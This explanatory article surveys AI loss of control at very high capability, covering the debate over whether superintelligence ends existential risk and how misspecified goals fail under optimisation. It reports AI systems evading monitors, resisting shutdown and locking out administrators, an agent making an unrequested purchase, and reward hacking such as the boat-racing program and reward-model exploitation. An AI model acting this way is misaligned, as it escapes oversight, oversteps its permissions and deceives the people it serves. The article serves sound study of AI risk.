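# Loss of Control and New Failure Modes at Very High AI Capability

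## What very high capability and loss of control mean

Loss of control is a situation in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside human control and there is no clear way to regain it. The concern is about as old as the computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how bad it would be. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

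Much of this debate concerns systems that companies might build within a few years. Part of it concerns later AI systems, so much more capable than people that little except the laws of physics would limit them. Some writers expect such capability to end most catastrophic risk, since a civilisation that could do nearly anything could also protect itself from nearly any threat. Others expect it to replace familiar dangers with new ones.

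### Superintelligence, technological maturity and near-omnipotence

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for about two decades, but they are not superintelligent because they only play chess. The definition concerns only performance, so a superintelligence might have any goals or none, and might be one machine or a million cooperating copies.

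Technological maturity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the state of a civilisation whose control over nature is close to the feasible maximum. Superintelligence might lead to it, but this could take a long time, because a machine that had designed a fusion plant or a treatment for ageing would still need mines, factories and years of trials. *Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) imagines a world with the "almost magical powers" of superintelligence at its disposal, in which human labour no longer serves any practical purpose and people can reshape human nature itself. To explore the meaning of life in such a world, Bostrom assumes that people developed superintelligence safely and use it well. Writers on loss of control dispute whether that assumption is justified.

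Near-omnipotent capability is the power to do almost anything that physics, available resources and other agents allow. For example, a system confined to one planet's energy and metals could be near-omnipotent there but unable to move a star.

### Limits that remain at the top

Energy limits how fast any machine can compute. Quantum mechanics sets a maximum of 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where E is the machine's energy and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. This is roughly 6 × 10³³ operations per second for each joule. The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the formula to an imaginary one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turns its entire mass into energy for computing. By E = mc², where c is the speed of light, one kilogram is equivalent to about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. HPCwire (2000) put that at some 10⁴⁰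 times the speed of a Pentium 4, a desktop chip of that time. According to Lloyd, the limit is the same whether the machine uses vacuum tubes, transistors or quarks, and whether it has one fast processor or many slow ones. Theorists have since described schemes with quantum memory that would escape this bound. Memory is also limited, because no region of space can hold more information than a black hole with the same surface area. A system could exceed every human mind while staying far below all these limits.

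The speed of light limits coordination. A signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are, and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A civilisation spread across the galaxy could not have a central government in the ordinary sense, because its distant parts would have to act on news tens of thousands of years old.

More hardware is not enough to solve some problems. Suppose a plan involves 300 yes-or-no choices and the best method is to try every combination. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Lloyd's laptop, checking one per operation, would need around 4 × 10³⁹ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Each further choice doubles the work. Often a cleverer method does exist, and a superintelligence ought to be good at finding such methods, so nobody knows how many of the problems that look hard today would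 stay hard. Other limits are proven. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. *The Structure of Opacity* (rfarell, 2025) argues more generally that a superintelligence would be much better than people at finding structure and proving theorems but still could not answer every question.

Chaotic systems are hard to predict far ahead because tiny differences in their starting state grow until they dominate the outcome. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* considers a ball bouncing between round disks. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision, so after 12 collisions an error the size of an atom has grown by a factor of roughly 240 million (5¹²) and is as large as the disks. Measuring the position five times more precisely extends the prediction by only one collision, and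 Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfect precision. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* concludes that even an arbitrarily intelligent system could not know some important things about the future.

The essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits prediction, so that nobody can forecast the weather more than two weeks ahead, but argues that such limits would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity and taking over. This seems right. Chaos limits people's predictions too, and steering a system takes less foresight than predicting it. A pinball player can correct the ball's course as it falls without needing to know where it will be 12 bounces later.

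Other agents of equal power are the only limit on a superintelligence that depends on history rather than on physics or mathematics. Two superintelligences of similar strength could each block much of what the other wanted to do, but this limit would disappear if a single system or its owner pulled far enough ahead. Bostrom calls a lead large enough for its holder to dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Even then, some defences would hold against an opponent of any ability, such as encrypting a message with a random key that is as long as the message, kept secret and used only once.

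### Loss of control, active and passive

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (those that can do a wide variety of tasks) come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish two forms. In active loss of control, a system undermines human control, for example by evading its monitors, concealing what it has done or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people give up control by relying too heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions of society. This can happen even if the system follows every instruction. For example, a ministry has lost some control over its budget if its staff can no longer draw one up without an AI system.

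Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for the active form of loss of control. A system must have the abilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI system has for affecting the world, and what its operators permit it to do. A model with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. In February 2026, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would make loss of control possible.

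Definitions vary, and the differences have practical consequences. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, loss of control covers risks from people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that includes a system that cheats on a test today. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, respond by grading the outcomes. They use two measures. Severity is the number of people an event harms and how badly it harms them, and persistence is the difficulty of interrupting the harm once it has begun. They arrive at three grades:

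- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. OpenAI's agent Operator, which a user had told only to find the cheapest option, went ahead and made the purchase without asking.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery is slow even after people pull the systems offline.
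- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. The plain case is human extinction, after which nobody remains to take control back.

Stix and colleagues set the lower boundary at about $1.4 billion in losses and the upper boundary at existential catastrophe. The lower figure is the $1 billion threshold at which the United States government counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event in 2011, adjusted for inflation. The researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their economic cost. They classed eight of the 12 as Bounded and four as Strict. Because none fell below $1.4 billion, they conclude that Deviation, the only grade that has occurred so far, is not really loss of control.

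The grades are useful terms, but the measurement behind them is weak. Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic cost for both axes of their graph, severity and persistence, so a short disaster and a long one that costs as much appear at the same point. They also leave out the gradual disempowerment of people because they consider it too uncertain, so the scale excludes most of what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

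### Alignment and existential catastrophe

Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. Whether a system counts as aligned depends on whose intentions matter. Bengio and colleagues list developers, users, particular communities and society as a whole, whose intentions can conflict. For example, a system perfectly aligned with a criminal user is a danger to everyone else. Alignment also would not guarantee control. Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved the alignment problem, ordinary malfunctions would still happen occasionally, and one could trigger a loss of control if the system had broad enough access and permissions.

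An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. The second half of the definition takes in futures with many living people in them. Bostrom divides such catastrophes into four classes, according to where they leave humanity in relation to technological maturity:

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
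- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there, for instance because civilisation collapses and does not recover.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches technological maturity in a form that is bad and beyond repair, such as a tyranny that nobody can ever remove.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

All four scenarios that Stix and colleagues grade as Strict end in extinction. A world where people live comfortably but have no say over their future would be hard to place on a scale measured in dollars, though it could still count as flawed realisation.

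Existential security is a lasting state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is very low. Duration matters because even a small annual risk accumulates. A steady risk of one in a thousand each year leaves only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand years.

### AI systems in late 2026

AI systems of late 2026 are not superintelligent, although they are improving very quickly on some kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. The most recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, who relies on reporting by The Information. Progress is clearest where a computer can check the answer. The models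 did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The speed of progress is also uncertain. After reviewing internal data at the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated that the firm was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the published version, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam objects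 to the whole approach in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling much shorter tasks in real research, and that the gap between practice and forecast is widening. Even on the most generous reading, completing a week of checkable work is far short of outdoing the best humans at practically everything, and even further short of technological maturity.

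Bostrom's classes of existential catastrophe depend on whether a civilisation has reached technological maturity. Human extinction, as he defines it, and permanent stagnation can happen only to a civilisation that has not reached maturity, while flawed realisation and subsequent ruination can happen only to one that has. A civilisation that gains enough capability would therefore no longer face the first two but would become exposed to the other two. The definitions alone cannot settle which pair is more probable, or whether more capability lowers the total risk or changes what it consists of.

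## The argument that enough capability would end existential risk

Asteroids, engineered plagues and nuclear war endanger humanity partly because people understand such threats poorly, prepare for them late and cooperate badly against them. A superintelligence would be far better at science, planning and negotiation. If one existed and worked for humanity's benefit, the total risk might fall close to zero and stay there. That conclusion needs five premises:

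- Ability: a superintelligence could prevent the other catastrophes that threaten humanity.
- Direction: it would actually work to prevent them, because of its own goals or because the people in charge told it to.
- Coverage: its protection would extend to the whole world, including countries and laboratories that did not want it.
- Permanence: the arrangement would last for as long as there was anything to protect.
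- Completeness: no danger would remain beyond its power, including dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

Some of these could hold while others failed. A superintelligence able to cure any disease might belong to a firm that never asks it to do so. Another might protect its own country for centuries without acting against a dangerous laboratory abroad.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives the shortest version of the argument, which is that an aligned superintelligence would by definition not be a source of existential risk, and its superintelligence would make it powerful enough to eliminate every other source. These conclusions do not follow from the definitions. A system could greatly exceed the best humans and still fail to stop a war between two nuclear powers. Alignment with one government's intentions also does not protect everyone else.

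Bostrom's version, in *Superintelligence* (2014), adds a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, which could be a world government or an AI system. A singleton could hold every laboratory to the same rules and would have no rival to race or fight, which makes worldwide and lasting protection easier to imagine. But a singleton controlled by one self-interested group would be just as hard to remove as a benevolent one.

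In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at about one in ten. He thinks humanity could still reach existential security, but he expects much of the improvement to come from humanity growing more prudent, patient and united, rather than from greater capability.

### State risks and step risks

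Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time humanity spends in some condition. For example, each year that countries keep nuclear arsenals adds a little to the chance that they will use them. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence, and humanity faces it only once. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls this "transition risk" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people at most tasks). The argument for safety through capability is that humanity should accept one step risk to stop many state risks from accumulating.

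Whether that is a reason to hurry depends on how large the risks are. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumes that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Both figures are the author's rough guesses. Ord estimates the state risks at about 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural risks together, and about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. A year's delay would therefore remove about one percentage point of AI risk and add only a few thousandths of a point of state risk. On these figures, protection against asteroids or nuclear war is not a good reason to rush to build a superintelligence.

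Other step risks make a better case for speed. Synthetic biology might one day let almost anyone cause an existential catastrophe, and humanity might get through that transition more safely with an aligned superintelligence to help. According to the paper, delay does more harm than good if the risk from everything except AI is above about 1 per cent a year. Its own figures put that threshold nearer 2 per cent. Waiting a year raises the chance of surviving the launch from 50 to 51 per cent, a relative improvement of one part in fifty, which a background risk of about 2 per cent would cancel.

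### What follows if risk never falls

The philosopher David Thorstad has shown how much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on whether risk eventually falls. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let v be the value of one century of human existence and r the chance of extinction in each century, with both constant. Humanity enjoys the first century's value only if it survives that century, so the century contributes (1 − r)v. The next contributes (1 − r)²v, and so on. The sum of this endless series is

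v(1 − r)/r.

The whole future is worth 4v, or as much as four centuries like this one, if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 9v if the risk is 10 per cent.

Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the rest, which comes to v/r, so the reduction is worth fr × v/r = fv. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, and eliminating it is worth one century, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. A higher risk leaves more to remove, but it also shortens the future survivors can expect, and the two effects cancel exactly.

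Eliminating this century's risk is worth far more if risk falls afterwards. Suppose risk is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every later one. If humanity survives this century, the expected value is 1,000v, made up of v for this century and 999v for later ones. With an 80 per cent chance of surviving, the future is worth 800v today. Eliminating this century's risk raises that to 1,000v, a gain of 200v, compared with a gain of only v when risk stays at 20 per cent for ever.

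The "time of perils" hypothesis, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a limited period. Thorstad's calculations show that the value of reducing risk this century depends on both the length of that period and the level of risk afterwards. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, for dangerous periods lasting between 2 and 50 centuries.

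| Risk per century afterwards | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The last column is so low because, at a 20 per cent risk per century, humanity has only about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving the 50 centuries before the world becomes safe.

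Reducing risk is still worth much less when risk is high, even if later centuries are more valuable than this one. In *High risk, low reward*, the later version of the argument, Thorstad assumes that value grows with the square of time, so the tenth century is worth a hundred times the present one. If v is the value of the present century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5v when the risk is 20 per cent per century and 49,950v when it is 0.2 per cent.

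Thorstad also considers an action that lowers risk by a fraction f in every century, which is worth (v/r) × f/(1 − f). At a starting risk r of 20 per cent, a 90 per cent cut is worth 45v and a 99.9 per cent cut is worth 4,995v. Eliminating the risk completely would have infinite value, though Thorstad knows of no proposed action that could do so. A superintelligence that satisfied all five premises would eliminate the risk or come very close.

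### Doubts about the time of perils

Thorstad considers the time of perils hypothesis poorly supported. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will be more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise, and anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why.

One proposed explanation is greater wisdom. Thorstad finds this vague, and he tests it on unity, one of the virtues Ord hopes humanity will acquire. India and China each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so a single actor representing all of humanity would have fewer than seven times as many people to protect as either country has now. It would therefore have less than seven times as much reason to prevent extinction, and the hypothesis needs a far larger change than that.

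Settling other planets is another. It would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of the total risk in Ord's estimates. It would do little in the near term against engineered pathogens or a hostile superintelligence, which could also reach Mars. Settling other star systems might protect people better, but only after many millennia, and the table above shows that safety is worth little if it comes late.

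Thorstad does not answer the argument from AI. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, he acknowledges that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he sets the possibility aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious gap because AI is, according to a Rethink Priorities report by David Bernard, the most commonly discussed way of reducing future risk. Thorstad's doubts therefore apply to the other routes to safety and do not address the five premises.

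*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, objects to treating AI as a danger that returns every century. Superintelligence might be impossible, or humanity might survive its arrival, and in either case the risk need not continue. The critique also questions whether anyone can know that the risk is constant. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year. That sounds plausible over a century, but over 10,000 years it implies a survival chance of less than 1 in 22,000, which the critique considers much too low. It suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something, perhaps a benign singleton, will make humanity safe for good. When a reader asked why the figure was not 0.5 or 50 per cent, the author answered that it was a subjective judgement.

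Even a small chance of lasting safety greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. If there is a 10 per cent chance that risk drops from 20 to 0.1 per cent after this century, and a 90 per cent chance that it never drops, then removing this century's risk is worth 0.1 × 200v + 0.9 × v, or 20.9v. Nearly all of this value comes from the case in which risk drops. The reply therefore supports the importance of reducing risk now, but it does not show that lasting safety is likely.

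### Economic models of growth and risk

Economists have proposed a reason for risk to fall that does not depend on wisdom. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, while they have more to lose by dying. The economist Charles Jones argued in 2016 that this can make it worthwhile to slow growth, or to move research towards safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to existential risk in 2020, in a model in which society divides its workers between producing goods and producing safety. The chance of catastrophe in each period is

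δ = k × C^ε / H^β,

where C is the output of consumer goods, H is the output of safety, and k, ε and β are constants. If both outputs double, risk changes by a factor of 2^(ε − β). With ε = 1 and β = 1.5 it falls by 29 per cent, and with the two values exchanged it rises by 41 per cent. A society that gets richer can offset some of that rise by moving workers from consumer goods to safety. Under a range of assumptions, the best policy makes risk rise for a time and then fall towards zero. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have claimed to find it in pollution.

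Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils but has several objections. He argues that advances in technology, not consumption, make engineered pathogens and rogue AI dangerous. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. The result also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but in practice each country would prefer to leave the expense of safety to others. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* calls the equation a vast simplification and concludes that the paper should change an undecided reader's view only a little.

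Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model so that technology itself creates the danger. A is the level of technology, which sets the most that society could consume. Society chooses a fraction x of that maximum and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is Ax, and the chance of catastrophe in each period is

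δ = k × A^α × x^β,

with β greater than both α and 1, and α greater than 0. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, risk doubles. If society halves x at the same time, people consume exactly as much as before and risk falls by half (2 × ¼). A richer society can therefore become safer without becoming poorer. Whether it chooses to do so depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

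Even if the annual risk of catastrophe, δ, falls steadily, catastrophe may still be certain eventually. The chance of avoiding it forever is e^(−X), where X is the total of δ over all future time, so permanent survival is possible only if X is finite. X is finite if δ falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the number of years from now, but not if it falls only in proportion to 1/t.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if each level of technology carries its own state risk, faster progress means less time at the dangerous levels. If technology stopped advancing, any constant risk would eventually produce a catastrophe. They imagine sending the world back to 1924 repeatedly. The risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs each time, and eventually one would go wrong. In a 2025 revision, they write that the growth rate with the lowest total risk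 is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss limits to this conclusion. It applies when progress speeds up in every technology together, and speeding up only the dangerous ones can make survival impossible. It is also weaker for step risks. In Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each new technology is a separate gamble, so faster progress only brings the gambles forward, while stopping would avoid the later ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their new model meets Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. It does answer his point about consumption, but it still assumes coverage (one planner sets policy for everybody) and completeness (the danger shrinks to nothing if society gives up enough consumption) rather than deriving them.

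### Bostrom on when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk would be worth taking for the people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for a fatal heart condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades unless medicine changes radically.

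His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. People have on average about 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence developed treatments that kept everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect around 1,400 years. Launching with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

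(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

The model provides little evidence on whether capability ends existential risk, because almost all of the gain comes from medicine. If a successful launch left in place a 20 per cent risk per century from other catastrophes, life expectancy would be about 340 years instead of 1,400, but the threshold would fall only to about 88 per cent. Bostrom writes that an aligned superintelligence could help to avoid wars and counter new bioweapons, but his result would hold even if it did neither.

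A launch can usually be delayed rather than abandoned, so he also calculates the best delay. The best wait is short if safety research is very fast, because little time is needed, or very slow, because waiting is then nearly useless while people continue to die. The longest waits come at rates in between, and if the initial risk is extremely high and research makes no progress, the best choice is never to launch. In a further model, he assumes that safety research speeds up for weeks or months once developers have the actual system to study, and then slows again. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before using it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on assumed rates of progress, which nobody has yet measured for a superintelligence.

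According to Bostrom's summary, Jones studied a related choice in 2024, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries a constant annual risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If the AI also reduces deaths from other causes, the planner should accept much more risk.

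Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. Someone who counts them would be far less willing to gamble, since extinction would also prevent all of their lives. Bostrom showed in 2003 that, on this view, very long delays could be best if they lowered existential risk. In the post that accompanied the paper, he says he had planned to analyse this perspective too but left it for future work. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom denies that the models by themselves imply a policy, although he also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as moving the work to less careful countries or into secret military programmes.

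### How AI might fail to lower the risk

A Rethink Priorities report on the AI version of the time of perils lists 18 premises that might be necessary to show that reducing existential risk, mainly from AI, matters overwhelmingly more than other causes. Many of them concern ethics or the quality of future lives. Five are that an aligned AI could solve the other existential risks, that it could stop any misaligned rival, that it would stay aligned indefinitely, that it would never fall under the control of bad actors, and that no unknown danger would remain.

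Even if AI makes the world much richer, people might still be unable to end existential risk, because wealth does not automatically bring safety. The report suggests that wars between great powers may be harder to prevent than natural disasters, and that AI could make them more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers might also have to limit a system's abilities to keep it aligned, and the systems that people could trust might then be too weak to protect them.

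Worldwide protection could require severe restrictions on freedom. If attacking with biological weapons were inherently easier than defending against them, an AI system would have to stop people from making or using them, and the necessary surveillance might be politically unacceptable.

Ending existential risk permanently requires every successor system to keep the right goals and resist corruption. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest in *AGI and Lock-In* that a dominant aligned AI would probably withstand misaligned challengers. Rethink Priorities considers such claims speculative.

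Completeness is the hardest premise to check because nobody can list dangers that are still unknown. An aligned AI might itself speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies, so humanity could get safely through one dangerous period and then enter another.

The report multiplies probabilities to show how quickly doubts accumulate. If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50 per cent chance of being true, the conclusion would have a 0.00038 per cent chance. At 75 per cent each, the chance would be 0.56 per cent. Rethink Priorities warns against taking these figures literally. Almost any claim looks improbable once it is divided into enough steps, and the steps here are not independent. For example, an AI capable of preventing engineered pandemics would probably also be better at stopping a misaligned rival.

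The five premises at the start of this section are easier to satisfy, because they concern only safety and not how good the future would be. With the same simplifications, if each premise has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about 3 per cent. At 75 per cent each it is 24 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 59 per cent. More capability would make the ability premise more likely to hold, and probably the coverage and permanence premises too, since a stronger system could better enforce its decisions everywhere and defend its position. But more capability does not by itself make the direction right, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals could use the same strength to impose them on the whole world and keep them in place.

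## Wrong goals pursued with great competence

Nobody can write down everything people want, so developers train AI systems to pursue something they can measure. A firm that wants helpful answers might reward answers that people rate highly. The measurable goal is a proxy that always differs somewhat from what people want. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game. Its proxy was the game's score, and it collected points by circling in a lagoon instead of finishing the race.

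Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When AI systems optimize a proxy for their intended goal, a strong system searches far more widely than a weak one, so it is more likely to find cases where a high score on the proxy doesn't serve the goal. A weak system may never find these cases. The amount of harm depends on the kind of error in the proxy.

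### How selection magnifies error

Let V be the true value of an option, X the error in measuring it, and U the score that the system sees:

U = V + X.

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with an average of zero and the same variance. The average true value among options with a given score U is then U/2, so on average half of any gain in the score is real. If the error's variance is nine times that of the true value, only a tenth of the gain is real.

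The best-scoring of 1,000 such options has, on average, a score of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3, measured in standard deviations of V. For the best of a million, the score averages 6.9 and the true value 3.4. A larger search widens the gap between score and value but still raises the value, so stronger optimisation is worth having in this case.

The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that selecting for ever higher U can then return the average of V to its level before selection. The table compares two kinds of error, each with three times the variance of V. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and the average of V before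 selection is zero.

| Minimum score U | Average V, normal error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.03 |

At a minimum score of 3, the two proxies look almost equally good. At a minimum of 100, selecting on the second is nearly useless, because almost every option that scores that high has one enormous error in its score and is otherwise ordinary. A developer who had tested both proxies only with weak optimisation would have had little warning of this failure.

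The theorem assumes that V and the error X are independent, that V has a finite average, and that extreme values of V are much rarer than equally extreme errors. The error must also be "subexponential", which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them nearly always accounts for almost all of it. Kwa and colleagues also proved a reassuring counterpart. If the error is independent of V and has a thin enough tail, and V has no upper limit, selecting for higher U raises V without limit.

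The reassuring result requires the error to be independent of V. Kwa and colleagues give an example where V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V is within 1 of its average and zero otherwise. The error has thin tails and averages zero at every level of V. Yet selecting for extreme scores still returns V to its average, because only mediocre options can have their scores raised by error.

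### Penalties for straying from the starting model

Developers already try to limit this problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, people compare answers, and a second model, the "reward model", learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model, usually subtracting a penalty from the score for moving away from the chatbot's original behaviour. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

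Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty can fail if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance that an ordinary answer scores above t is 1/t³. A chatbot could behave normally except that one answer in 10,000 scores above a million. Its average score would rise by at least 100, but the KL divergence would be only about 0.003, so the penalty would barely increase. Users would get answers no better than before. This result holds even if V and X are not independent. It proves that such behaviour exists, but not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think that training with a fixed penalty would more likely raise the score and the divergence together, in which case true value might rise too.

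Kwa and colleagues also examined two publicly available reward models by scoring thousands of random or machine-written texts and searching for texts with unusually high scores. Most results fitted thin tails, although one set was ambiguous, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimizing too hard against small reward models makes true performance fall. Because this happens even though the tails seem thin, Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and value are not independent in practice. The reassuring theorem would then not apply to real chatbots either.

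Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent extreme scores but could create a new error. For example, a trading system whose penalty reached its maximum at a loss of a million dollars would be penalized no more for losing a billion.

### Goals that leave something out

A proxy can also measure some things perfectly and ignore others. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, people value several features of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, but the system's goal includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that under certain conditions, optimising any such incomplete goal for long enough makes people's total welfare arbitrarily low.

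In a small example, ten units of a resource can be split between two goods, a and b, and people's welfare is ln a + ln b. The system's goal is only to increase a. At first a and b are both 1, eight units are unused, and welfare is zero. The system puts the unused units into a, which raises a to 9 and welfare to 2.2. After that, it can increase a only by taking from b. When a reaches 9.99, b has fallen to 0.01 and welfare to −2.3, so the last tenth of the increase in a lowers welfare by more than the rest raised it.

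The conclusion requires that welfare increase with every feature, that the features compete for resources, and that losing the neglected features can reduce welfare by more than gains in the measured ones can make up for. If b were a minor luxury, losing all of it would do limited harm. The optimiser must also keep pursuing the same goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better if they update the goal as they see its effects, but this requires a system that lets them.

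### Perverse instantiation and infrastructure profusion

Bostrom describes two ways in which a superintelligence could turn a goal that sounds harmless into a disaster. In the first, which he calls "perverse instantiation", the system satisfies the literal goal in a way that defeats the purpose of those who set it. If the goal is to make people smile, it might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. A superintelligence would know that nobody had wanted this, but that knowledge would not stop it if its goal was the smiles rather than the wishes behind them.

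In the second, "infrastructure profusion", the system converts enormous resources into equipment for pursuing its goal. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about prime numbers, is true. It turns the solar system, including the atoms in the bodies of the mathematicians who wanted the answer, into computers for the calculation. Giving a system a modest goal may not prevent this. A system told to make exactly a million paperclips could keep building instruments to recount them, because it could never be completely certain that it had made the right number.

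Modern chatbots usually understand what a request means, so a crude misreading of instructions looks less likely than it did in 2014. But a system can understand an intention without pursuing it, and the boat-racing program shows that training can reward a different goal from the one its developers intended. The paperclip example also assumes a system that tries to maximise something without limit. A system that stopped when the result was good enough would be less dangerous, as long as it didn't keep going because of a tiny doubt about whether it had succeeded.

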